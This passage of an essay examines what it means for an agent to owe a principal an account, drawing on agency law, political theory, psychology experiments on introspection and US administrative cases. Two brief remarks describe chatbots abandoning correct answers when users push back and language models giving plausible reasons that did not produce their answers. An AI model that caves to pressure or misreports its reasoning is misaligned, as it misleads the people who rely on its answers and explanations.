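The judges held that the agents' duty lasted until the parties exchanged binding contracts. They awarded the owner £591, the £600 difference between the two offers less the agents' commission on it. Because the agents had acted in good faith, they kept their commission on the sale. Lord Justice Sargant said that agents must pass on any information likely to materially influence the principal's decision to proceed, even if it comes from an outside source. He gave the example of news that a public authority planned to take the property for an improvement scheme.

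By that reasoning, Paul's frank letter came too late. Helen needed to hear about Ms Reed's offer on the Wednesday, when she could still have told him to wait. Paul was authorised to sign, so he could sell without her approval, but that gave him no obvious reason to keep a higher offer from her. Helen's loss would be harder to measure than the flat owner's, because Ms Reed might never have got her mortgage.

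However, a principal can't always have every material fact. DeMott notes that the duty in section 8.11 does not apply where disclosure would breach a superior duty to someone else. In the Privy Council case *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), the owners of two neighbouring houses in Bermuda had hired the same estate agents. The American businessman Ross Perot agreed to buy one house and then offered $2.5 million for the other. The agents did not tell its owner, Kelly, about the first purchase, and he accepted. Kelly argued that he could have asked for more had he known that Perot wanted both houses, and the trial judge awarded him $200,000.

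The Privy Council agreed that the information was material but decided against Kelly. Estate agents act for many sellers at once, and Kelly knew this when he hired them, so his contract could not have required them to reveal another client's confidential business. The decision makes commercial sense, but Kelly had negotiated without a fact that his own agents knew. He could have foreseen that they would keep other clients' secrets, but not that one of those secrets would concern his own buyer.

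An agent with a personal interest in the deal must disclose more before he acts. If Mr Okafor had promised Paul the job of letting the house afterwards, Paul would have needed Helen's consent to take that benefit. The American Law Institute says that to get her consent, he must disclose everything he knows or should know that "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". That is also a good test of what to include in an ordinary account.

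As DeMott describes them, sections 8.11 and 8.12 deal with facts and property. A court might treat an agent's motive as a material fact, especially a corrupt motive, but neither section expressly requires the agent to justify his choice. Cranefield and Oren report that the political scientist Schedler draws a related distinction between financial accounts, which follow set standards of accuracy, and narrative accounts, which excuse or justify what someone did. Paul could account for every pound of the £310,000 without telling Helen why it wasn't £325,000.

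### Records

Paul could not have written his full letter without keeping notes. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent has to decide during the task what to record, before anyone asks for an account. They find no simple rule for this. The agent and the questioner may disagree about what is relevant, events outside the agent's control may turn out to matter, and notes about one client may contain another's private business. They suggest that organisations may have to set their own requirements.

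Courts have had longer to work out what an agent must report about money and property. *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* quotes an earlier Restatement, from 1958, under which an agent should record the people involved, the dates, and the amounts he receives and pays, and take customary receipts. He has done enough if he acts reasonably by the standards of his trade. In a dispute over a shop, the Arkansas courts put the burden of keeping accurate records on the employee who ran it for the owner. That seems fair, since otherwise an agent could protect himself by writing nothing down.

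An inadequate account doesn't fulfil the duty either. According to the Law Gazette, the principal can keep challenging it until the agent produces a proper one. An agent who has mixed several clients' records together cannot use that as an excuse.

### Making the account intelligible

Suppose Paul had answered Helen by sending his entire file, including 200 emails, a call log and the survey. Ms Reed's offer would have been in the file, but Helen would have had to find it. Waldron argues that an agent must tell his principal what he has been doing rather than leave her to find out for herself, and must do so in a form she can understand if at all possible. An accountant has to explain what a complicated tax change means for the client, and a lawyer has to explain a plea bargain. Waldron considers this part of accountability itself, not merely a step that helps the principal hold the agent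 accountable later.

Waldron uses the point against the common complaint that voters in a democracy do not know what their government is doing. He blames their rulers for this ignorance, whereas political scientists often treat it as a problem for voters to solve. He accepts that it is a practical problem for voters, but he calls a refusal to supply the information "simple insolence".

Some matters may be too technical for the principal to understand, however hard the agent tries to explain them. Waldron answers that a professional must find ways to overcome this difficulty as far as possible. An Illinois court reasoned similarly in *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, which DeMott discusses. A commodities broker charged fees that were hard to understand, and investors could not get the relevant information elsewhere. The court took this as a reason to require the broker to explain the fees to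 prospective clients, even before they became his principals.

A principal can also often understand the choice she cares about without the technical detail behind it. Helen doesn't need to know how banks assess a cracked wall to follow Paul's point that the mortgage was a gamble and her deposit was at stake. If she wants to know whether "about even" was a sensible estimate, she may need a surveyor to question him for her. Waldron describes a similar arrangement in politics, where legislative committees owe the public a duty to question ministers on its behalf. This only partly answers the objection, because Helen would then depend on the surveyor, who is her agent too. But she may find it easier to judge whether a surveyor is competent and independent than to judge the wall.

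Complete disclosure can also be useless. Cranefield and Oren think a human recipient is highly unlikely to have the time and ability to analyse an agent's whole record. They prefer a focused account that the two sides refine through questions. In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake, and the human operator asks why. The robot first supplies only its planned route. Further questions reveal that it gave way to a rescue and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. Its rules allowed it to request a new aerial survey only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour. The route plan alone would not have led him to that rule, and he might have missed it in a complete log.

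A focused account lets the agent leave out whatever embarrasses him. Paul's focused two-sentence reply about the cash and the mortgage left out his failure to ring Helen. He should therefore include what would affect her judgement, and keep the full file available so that she can check his selection. Cranefield and Oren regard the right level of summary as an open research question, because it depends on what the recipient can understand and wants to know.

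DeMott explains that, under section 8.11, a principal may also tell her agent that she does not wish to receive a particular kind of information. Helen, for example, could have asked Paul not to tell her about offers below £300,000. Company directors have less freedom to do this because their own duties to the company limit how far they can shield themselves from what its senior officers know.

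## How does owing an account differ from being responsive?

Helen might call Paul responsive because he answers her emails, does what she wants, or changes his mind when she gives him a good reason. Writers on accountability use the word in all three ways, and sometimes cite one another without noticing the difference. Being responsive in any of these ways is neither necessary nor sufficient for owing someone an account.

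### Answering questions

Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) are computer scientists who study what robots and drones should record about themselves. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, they use "responsiveness" to mean answering questions. They say an accountable agent must also be able to make a decision, and they support this by quoting Lindberg's remark that a puppet cannot be accountable.

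Lindberg, however, was writing about following people's wishes. An agent who followed his principal's every wish would have made no decision of his own for her to question. But a minister who answers every question from parliament may still have made many decisions of his own. Kacianka and colleagues are right that answering questions is not enough, but they need a reason other than Lindberg's.

A clerk at a railway station's enquiry desk can be responsive without owing an account of the company's decisions. She can tell a passenger that the company has cancelled the 8.15 to York because a driver is ill, and that the next train leaves at 8.40. She may answer fifty such questions correctly, but she didn't cancel the train, so if the passenger asks why the company had no spare driver, she can repeat what she has heard without having to defend it. A passenger who finds the explanation feeble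 has grounds to think less of the company, but not of her. The manager who cancelled the train owes an account to his directors, who can ask why he chose that train and not another, and can decide that his reason was a poor one.

The clerk owes her employer an account of her own work, such as whether she gives out the right times, but she is not answerable for the cancellation.

Bovens (2010) argues in *Two Concepts of Accountability* that being held to account differs from the "non-committal provision of information" because it carries the possibility of consequences. These can be as mild as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, but the clerk at the desk does not face even that for the cancelled train.

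Demanding an explanation can also produce information that nobody had before. Cranefield and Oren report the view of Jonathan Fox, who has studied how transparency and accountability are related in public institutions. Fox calls transparency opaque when an institution only gives out information it already holds. If people can also demand explanations, they learn new things about how the institution behaves, and Fox counts this as a soft form of accountability. The hard form requires that someone can also impose sanctions or secure compensation. The railway company may never have written down why it keeps so few spare drivers, so the clerk would have nothing to look up. A parliamentary committee could make the company work out its reasons and state them.

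The clerk does her job well if she waits for passengers to come to the window, but an accountable agent must sometimes speak unasked, as Paul should have done about Ms Reed's offer. An agent can also answer badly and still be accountable. An official who takes three weeks to send a committee a rude reply owes it an account throughout.

### Doing what the principal wants

Political scientists usually use "responsiveness" differently, to mean following people's wishes. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, lists it as one of five dimensions of accountability, with transparency, liability, controllability and responsibility. Cranefield and Oren explain that his notion covers both the demands of the people an organisation serves, which it can discover by polling or consulting them, and their needs, meaning the goals it ought to pursue for them. Demands and needs can conflict, as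 when patients demand antibiotics for a cold and a clinic that attends to their needs refuses.

Mulgan (2000), in *'Accountability': An Ever-Expanding Concept?*, resists this broad usage. He accepts that there is a connection, and in a passage that Cranefield and Oren quote, he says that the general purpose of accountability is to make agents or subordinates act as their superiors wish. But calling someone to account is only one way of doing this, and he warns that using the same word for the other ways may weaken the importance of outside scrutiny. A bakery that makes more rye bread because customers keep buying it gives them what they want, even though nobody has called the baker to account.

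Even as a statement of purpose, Mulgan's formula does not fit every case. Politicians appoint senior judges, and voters elect the politicians, but a judge should not decide a case according to what either group wants. Lindberg says that judicial institutions are generally accountable for being *non*-responsive. Junior officials are in a similar position when a superior's order breaks the law or the rules of their office. A judge who gives in to an angry crowd has more to answer for than one who ignores it, but if accountability included doing as others wish, ignoring the crowd would make a judge less accountable.

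Lindberg treats responsiveness as a result that some kinds of accountability aim for, not as part of what accountability is. For example, shareholders question directors largely to make them pay attention to what shareholders want, and voters question politicians for the same reason.

Stone and Sheldrick (2017), who draw on Mulgan, add that an accountable agency only has to meet expectations that are legitimate under law, good administrative practice or shared political values. Suppose residents want a council to refuse planning permission because they dislike the applicant's religion. The planning officer may have to explain her decision to the council, but she does not have to give the residents what they want.

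Some organisations offer responsiveness when people have asked for accountability. Waldron imagines a government medical service that answers calls for accountability by pointing to the review cards its patients fill in. The service decides what to do with the cards, so they give patients no power over it. It owes an account to all the people in whose name it acts, including those who have never been its patients. *ICANN, Inc* (2009), a paper from the Internet Governance Project, made a similar complaint about ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain name system. ICANN gave the public many chances to take part and comment, and the paper used three of ICANN's reforms to argue that participation can displace accountability. Comments and review cards may still improve a service, perhaps faster than an annual report would, but the people who submit them cannot require the service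 to explain why it ignored them.

Bovens offers a reason why the confusion persists. In American debate especially, people often use "accountable" to praise officials who behave openly and fairly, which brings it close to "responsive". Elsewhere, scholars more often use it for an arrangement under which someone can demand an account. Bovens illustrates the first use with a dispute between the political scientists Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich over the duties of civil servants. Finer put obedience to the government of the day first, while Friedrich wanted "responsiveness to commonly felt needs and wants". Both ideals describe how an official should behave, and she could live up to either without anyone having the right to question her.

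### Burke and Bristol

Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament in 1774. Henry Cruger, who won the city's other seat, had told voters that they had a right to instruct their members. Burke disagreed in his victory speech. He said he would give their opinions great weight, but that a representative also owes his constituents his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

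Burke still gave his constituents his reasons. In 1777, during the war with the American colonies, he wrote a long public letter to Bristol's two sheriffs about his conduct on America. In it he attacked a new law that let the government hold people suspected of treason in the colonies without trial, and he explained why he had not spoken against it in the House of Commons. The following year he supported freer trade with Ireland, although Bristol's merchants feared the competition and wanted him to oppose it. He again wrote to explain himself.

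At the general election of September 1780, Burke went to Bristol and answered the complaints against him one by one. His critics said that he seldom visited the city, and they objected to his positions on Irish trade, imprisoned debtors and the rights of Roman Catholics. He told them that he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions". Three days after the speech he withdrew from the contest because he could see that he was going to lose, although Waldron writes that the voters put him out of office. Cruger had accepted instructions, but he lost his seat at the same election.

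Waldron concludes that accountability is different from instruction. He criticises two legal scholars, Alexander Aleinikoff and Samuel Issacharoff, for reading Burke's 1774 speech as a defence of not holding representatives accountable to their constituencies. Burke denied that voters could give their representative orders, but not that they could question him. Waldron adds that accountability probably matters more where there are no instructions. Voters who have told their member how to vote can check whether he did so, but voters who have left the choice to him need him to explain how he made it.

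The political theorist Russell Hardin took the opposite view, writing in a 2000 essay that he could not imagine what it would mean to hold a representative of Burke's kind accountable. Waldron replies in a footnote that he finds this difficult to understand, which dismisses the point rather quickly. Hardin may have worried that a man elected for his superior judgement can always say he saw further than his critics, and then it is hard to see what standard they could judge him by.

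But the voters of Bristol could judge Burke by a measure he had not agreed to. They could ask whether he had considered the effect of Irish competition on their trade and decide for themselves whether his answer was good enough, just as the owner of a house can choose how to judge a sale when she hears the agent's account. Their judgment may have been poor. Hardin's doubt would be stronger if Burke had been unwilling to give reasons or his constituents had been unable to follow them.

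The case also poses a difficulty for Waldron. Burke lost his seat partly because of his independence, and a member who cared more about keeping it might have quietly adopted the merchants' opinion. Lindberg, citing the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, warns that effective accountability can lead agents to do what is popular instead of what is right. Accountability can therefore push an agent towards following people's wishes, even though the two are not the same.

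### Adjusting to reasons

In moral philosophy, a person is responsive to reasons if she can recognise what counts for or against an action and adjust what she does accordingly. Many philosophers treat this capacity as a condition of controlling one's conduct. It differs from responding to someone's wishes. If Helen writes, "I'd rather you took Ms Reed's offer," she tells Paul what she wants. If she writes that the seller of the flat has agreed to wait until August, she gives him a fact that weakens the case for the cash, and he ought to think again even though she has expressed no preference. A client's frown gives an adviser no reason to abandon a sound recommendation, yet chatbots sometimes make a similar mistake by abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it.

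A walker who turns back when clouds gather is responding to reasons, but she doesn't owe anyone an explanation. Conversely, a finance director who ignored every warning about a bad investment still owes the shareholders an account, and they will probably ask first why he ignored the warnings.

### Expecting to justify oneself

Psychologists have studied whether people who expect to explain themselves pay more attention to their audience's wishes or to the merits of the question. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Among those who expected to justify themselves,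 some knew nothing about the other person's views, some expected a consistent liberal, and others a consistent conservative.

The researchers also varied the order of the task. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the rest committed to a rating first. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, and someone torn between horror at a crime and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

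| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, rating first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who did not know the listener's views showed the most complex thinking, and seemed to be anticipating objections from several sides. Those who knew the listener's views shifted towards them, whichever side the listener was on. People who had already given a rating did not shift, but having to justify it made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons why they were right. People who expected no conversation scored about the same on complexity whether they wrote or rated first, so commitment alone did not have this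 effect.

People became more responsive to a listener's wishes when they knew the listener's views, and more responsive to reasons when they didn't. Those who had already committed themselves to a position prepared to answer questions, but mostly in their own favour.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to drift towards a known listener's views almost automatically, whether or not they had first written down their thoughts. Only those who had written them down did, so the researchers concluded that people had tried to see the issues as the listener would, and had partly taken on that view. This would make the drift hard to detect, since people who have half persuaded themselves can defend their new opinions sincerely. In other cases the change is only for show. In a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's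 views and snap back once the audience has gone.

The experiment has limits. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05 out of 7, so most of its members were still fairly one-sided. The listener was another participant, with no authority to demand an account and no evident power to penalise anyone. An audience with such power might well have stronger effects, and Tetlock and colleagues cite two earlier findings that suggest this. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

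Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when having to justify oneself reduces errors of judgement, makes no difference or makes them worse. They concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reached their views, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Similarly, a chapter published by the National Academies reports that accountability can make people better at estimating probabilities and more attentive to evidence against their own view, but can also make them defensive and easily distracted by information of little value.

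Later research supports parts of this picture. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments and found that the most common effect of accountability was slower decisions. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment with professional regulators and students, modelled on a classic study. Accountability improved the regulators' recall, and they did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, however, advertising staff in a simulated meeting sometimes stressed information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate. Neither experiment repeated the 1989 design, so they support its general lesson more than its numbers.

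The findings suggest that a principal should tell the agent at the outset that she will want his reasons, but not reveal which choice she favours. She can't keep all her wishes secret. Helen has to tell Paul that she must have the money by 30 June, but she needn't add that she likes cash buyers. A principal should also expect an account given after the event to be partly a defence, since by then the agent has committed himself. Burke had already taken his stand on Irish trade when he wrote to the merchants. His letters were still an account, but the merchants had good reason to question them.

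An agent's readiness to follow other people's wishes does not settle whether he owes them an account, and all four combinations occur:

| | Owes them an account | Owes them no account |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows their wishes** | An estate agent who sells to a family because the owner prefers one, and must explain the sale to her | A baker who makes more rye bread because customers keep buying it |
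| **Does not follow their wishes** | Burke, who supported Irish trade against the wishes of Bristol's merchants | A king who treats the realm as his own property and ignores his subjects' petitions |

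## Must the one who gives the account be the one who decided?

Deciding and accounting for a decision are different acts, and Lindberg puts them at different steps of his sequence, with the principal's questions in between. Paul accepted Mr Okafor's offer and explained himself only after Helen wrote to ask. An agent may never account for a decision, and one person can account for a decision that another made. If Paul had moved to another firm before Helen wrote, the manager of his old office might have replied instead. She could have read his notes, defended the sale and offered to reduce the commission, but she could not have remembered why he accepted the cash offer.

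### Spokespeople and ministers

Governments often have one person make a decision and another explain it. Imagine an engineer in a transport ministry closes a bridge for three months because an inspection has found corrosion. A spokesman tells reporters about the corrosion. When one of them asks why the ministry did not impose a weight limit, which would have kept the bridge open to cars, the spokesman says the ministry thought a limit would be too hard to enforce. Later the minister, who had never heard of the bridge until it closed, gives a parliamentary committee the same reasons.

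Only the minister is giving an account. The spokesman, like the railway clerk, is passing on someone else's reasons, so he can do his job honestly even if he privately believes that the engineer panicked.

The minister can't keep that distance, because when she tells the committee that a limit would have been too hard to enforce, she offers this as a good enough reason for closing the bridge, and the committee can criticise her if it isn't. She also has authority over the engineer, so members who find the argument weak can press her to reopen the bridge and hold it against her if she refuses.

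She has to answer for the engineer's decision as well as for her supervision of him, because he answers to her and not to parliament. If she answered only for her own conduct, such as whom she appointed and what rules she gave them, she could end the hearing by showing that the engineer was well qualified and the rules were sensible, and parliament would never learn why the bridge was shut. Like the blameless lorry driver, she may owe people an explanation for something that was not her fault.

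This arrangement gives parliament one person to question, but she knows the reasons only second-hand. She has to ask the engineer why he did it, and he may make his reasons sound better than they were.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a philosophical reason for wanting to hear from the engineer himself. Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives the person's reason for acting. "Why did you close the bridge?" is a question of this kind. If someone's leg jerks as he falls asleep, he can't give a reason for it, although a doctor might give a cause.

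Anscombe pointed out that an action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under only some of them. So a man who does not know the water is poisoned can explain why he is pumping water but refuse to say why he is pumping poison.

People often explain an act by naming a larger one that it is part of. If a colleague asks Paul why he is ringing Mr Okafor's bank, he might say "I'm selling Helen's house" or "I'm going to accept his offer". From either answer, the colleague learns what the call is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between these two forms of answer.

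Anscombe also held that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her best-known illustration, which compares a shopper's list with one that an observer makes by looking in the basket. If both lists say butter and the basket contains margarine, the observer should correct his list, but the shopper's mistake is in his shopping, and he would be foolish to cross out "butter" and write "margarine". Similarly, Paul's idea of what he is doing guides what he does, while the trainee at the next desk can only record it.

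Not all philosophers have accepted this. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, notes that critics have called the claim confused and false, and she defends it by emphasising that this knowledge is practical. If she is right, Helen has a good reason to ask Paul and not the trainee, who would have to work out Paul's purpose from what he said and did. Paul can also tell her what would have changed his mind.

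However, the claim covers less than Helen might want. It concerns what a person is doing while he does it. Helen is asking afterwards, so Paul has to rely on memory. The claim also doesn't imply that Paul knows what made him so nervous about mortgages.

### Misreported reasons

Some psychologists think people know much less about their own reasons than they suppose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our judgements and choices. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.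 A survey in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns also found a bias towards the right.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it, and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall them.

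People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact.

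The last result suggests how people arrive at such answers. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people ask themselves what would plausibly have led to their judgement, instead of remembering how they reached it. When the plausible cause is the real one, they are right, but an outsider would have been right too. If this were how Paul explained his choice, the trainee could explain it equally well.

The stocking survey showed a bias across the group, but could not show that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected,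 then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even counting participants who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the researchers put the total at no more than 26%. Unlimited time to choose raised the detection rate somewhat, but making the two faces less alike did not. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

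Most people readily explained choices they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations had to be false, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they had chosen her for her dark hair. In other cases, people described the woman they had actually chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, so their original reasons had not always disappeared.

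Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) cites later work in which many people still missed such switches when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social effects.

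### How far the experiments reach

Paul's decision differed from these choices in ways that should make his report more reliable. The stockings were identical, so no shopper could have had a good reason to prefer one pair, whereas Paul was comparing two offers that differed in price and risk. Also, nobody deceived him about which offer he had accepted.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some limits of their studies. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their subjects did. They also acknowledged that people might have been right to think something else mattered more, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

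Critics have also questioned what the stocking survey tested. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about it, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the pair that looked finest, without knowing that its place on the table made it look finest. This is a fair defence of her self-knowledge, but an employer who relied on her to buy stockings would still want to know that their position affected her choice.

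*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that people can accurately report how they made a choice. It describes five studies with 1,144 people. In two of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.57 in a third study, which used films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes had guessed 0.44 on average.

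People could have worked out their weights by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The people who had made the choices still did better, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the outsiders' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films.

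These results support asking the person who decided, but not believing everything he says. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had nothing to gain by defending themselves, whereas Paul had a commission and a reputation to protect.

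### Standing by a reason

Even someone who is wrong about what caused his decision can commit himself to a reason for it. When Paul tells Helen that he took the cash because her deposit was at risk, he also tells her that this was a good enough reason to give up £15,000. If the deposit was safe, he has to admit that his argument fails. If he later turns down cash for another client in the same position, he has to explain the difference. Helen can hold him to all this even if Mr Okafor's impatience actually caused his decision. This fits Anscombe's philosophy, which does not treat a person's reasons as a kind of cause.

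The minister can commit herself in the same way without knowing what the engineer was thinking. This helps explain how she can give an account of his decision, but it also means she can defend the decision well and still be wrong about how he reached it.

A commitment is less useful to a principal who wants to know what the agent will do next. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who was friendly in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and believed it had made them like him less, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike the accent.

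A manager who rejects a job applicant could be just as sincere and just as mistaken. Suppose he says that she lacked experience, when her accent had put him off. His employer can hold him to the reason he gave and check whether he has hired others with no more experience. But to find out about the accent, she will have to compare many of his decisions, because he can't tell her about it. (Language models raise a similar problem when they give plausible reasons that did not produce their answers.)

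### Reasons supplied afterwards

American courts have had to decide whether a government agency may defend a decision with reasons it thought of later. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission, which regulates financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the proposed plan, they could have exchanged these for shares in the new company with a book value of about $1.16 million.

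The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It explained that it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no rule against managers buying shares. The Commission's lawyers then argued instead that the Commission had learned from long experience of reorganisations that managers had too much power over the process to be allowed to trade during it.

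The Court accepted that the Commission could have made a policy judgement of that kind, but the Commission had not done so. The Court had to measure the Commission's action by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Congress had given that judgement to the Commission, so judges could not make it on the Commission's behalf, even to uphold the order.

The Court treats other decision-makers differently. An appeal court will normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back just to get the same result would be wasteful. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds Congress never stated. He argues that the stricter rule for agencies rests on more than distrust of their lawyers.

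Justice Hugo Black dissented in 1943, thinking the Commission's reasons were already clear enough and complaining that the Court was only making it "use more words". He was partly right, since the Commission reconsidered and again refused to let the managers profit. This time it relied on its own experience and the purposes of the law, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the second order. The managers were no better off, but the body that Congress had chosen to make the judgement had now made it. An agency may therefore use a reason it thought of later, provided it decides again on that basis.

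The rule in *Chenery* requires an agency to rely on the reasons it gave when it acted, but those reasons can be false. The Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

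Internal documents suggested otherwise. Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.

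The Court voted five to four to send the decision back because the only reason Ross had given seemed "contrived". A different majority had found in the same case that the evidence supported the decision and that Ross had explained it reasonably. Only Chief Justice John Roberts was in both majorities. Ross's explanation was therefore an adequate argument for the question, but it was not his reason for asking it. The Court accepted that officials often also have political reasons they don't state, and that they may look for legal support for a policy they already favour.

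Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents could easily make accusations of insincerity. Justice Samuel Alito, whom WRAL quoted in *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that judges had authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his "real reasons". Their worry about endless inquiries into motive is reasonable, and the majority shared it enough to call the circumstances unusual. But if courts had to accept any adequate reason, an official could always satisfy them by hiring someone to find one. After the government dropped the question that July, the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought the remaining challenges were probably moot, but that the ruling could still matter for administrative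 law.

### When a defence is enough

Ross's policy director was looking for a defence, which is a reason that would have justified the decision whether or not anyone acted on that reason. Helen might instead want a true report of the reasons Paul acted on. The same statement can be both, but a principal sometimes needs only one.

A defence is enough when the person asking wants to know whether the result was sound and can judge that for herself. If Helen is considering whether the cash sale was a good bargain, she can work through the prices and the risk to her deposit, and it doesn't matter whether Paul did the same calculation. Likewise, someone deciding whether to drive over a bridge needs to know that the steel is thick enough, but doesn't need to know why the designer chose it.

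Helen needs a true report to decide whether to trust the agent again. If Paul took the cash because Mr Okafor was glaring at him, and it was a sensible choice only by luck, because of the deposit, Helen should think twice before giving him another house to sell. She also needs a true report to correct a fault. A rule that agents must wait overnight before accepting an offer would help with impatient buyers, but it wouldn't help with an agent who misunderstands mortgages.

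Some reasons are also forbidden, even when the decision looks good. If Mr Okafor had paid Paul a bribe, Helen would have grounds for complaint even if £310,000 was an excellent price. When a principal has chosen an agent for its judgement, as Congress chose the Commission, a defence written by someone else can't show that the agent used that judgement.

The manager who replies after Paul has left can give Helen an account, because she can take responsibility for the sale on the firm's behalf and put right what went wrong. She can learn Paul's reasons only from his notes or by ringing him. She should tell Helen which reasons come from the notes and which are her own. Otherwise Helen might credit Paul with an argument he never considered, and follow him to his new firm.

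## Why is a puppet not accountable, and how much freedom is enough?

Paul's manager can answer for the sale because Paul made a decision and she can find out what it was. Suppose instead that Helen had told him by phone what to say to each buyer, which offer to take and when to sign. If she later asked why he had turned down £325,000, he could only reply that she had told him to.

Lindberg writes that puppets acting as extensions of someone else's will are not legitimately objects of accountability, although in practice they sometimes become scapegoats. The word "scapegoat" implies that somebody else ought to be explaining. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

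1. To account for an act is to explain and justify a choice.
2. A puppet makes no choices, because another person's will settles everything it does.
3. A puppet therefore has no account to give.
4. Whoever controls the puppet did make a choice.
5. That person therefore owes the account.

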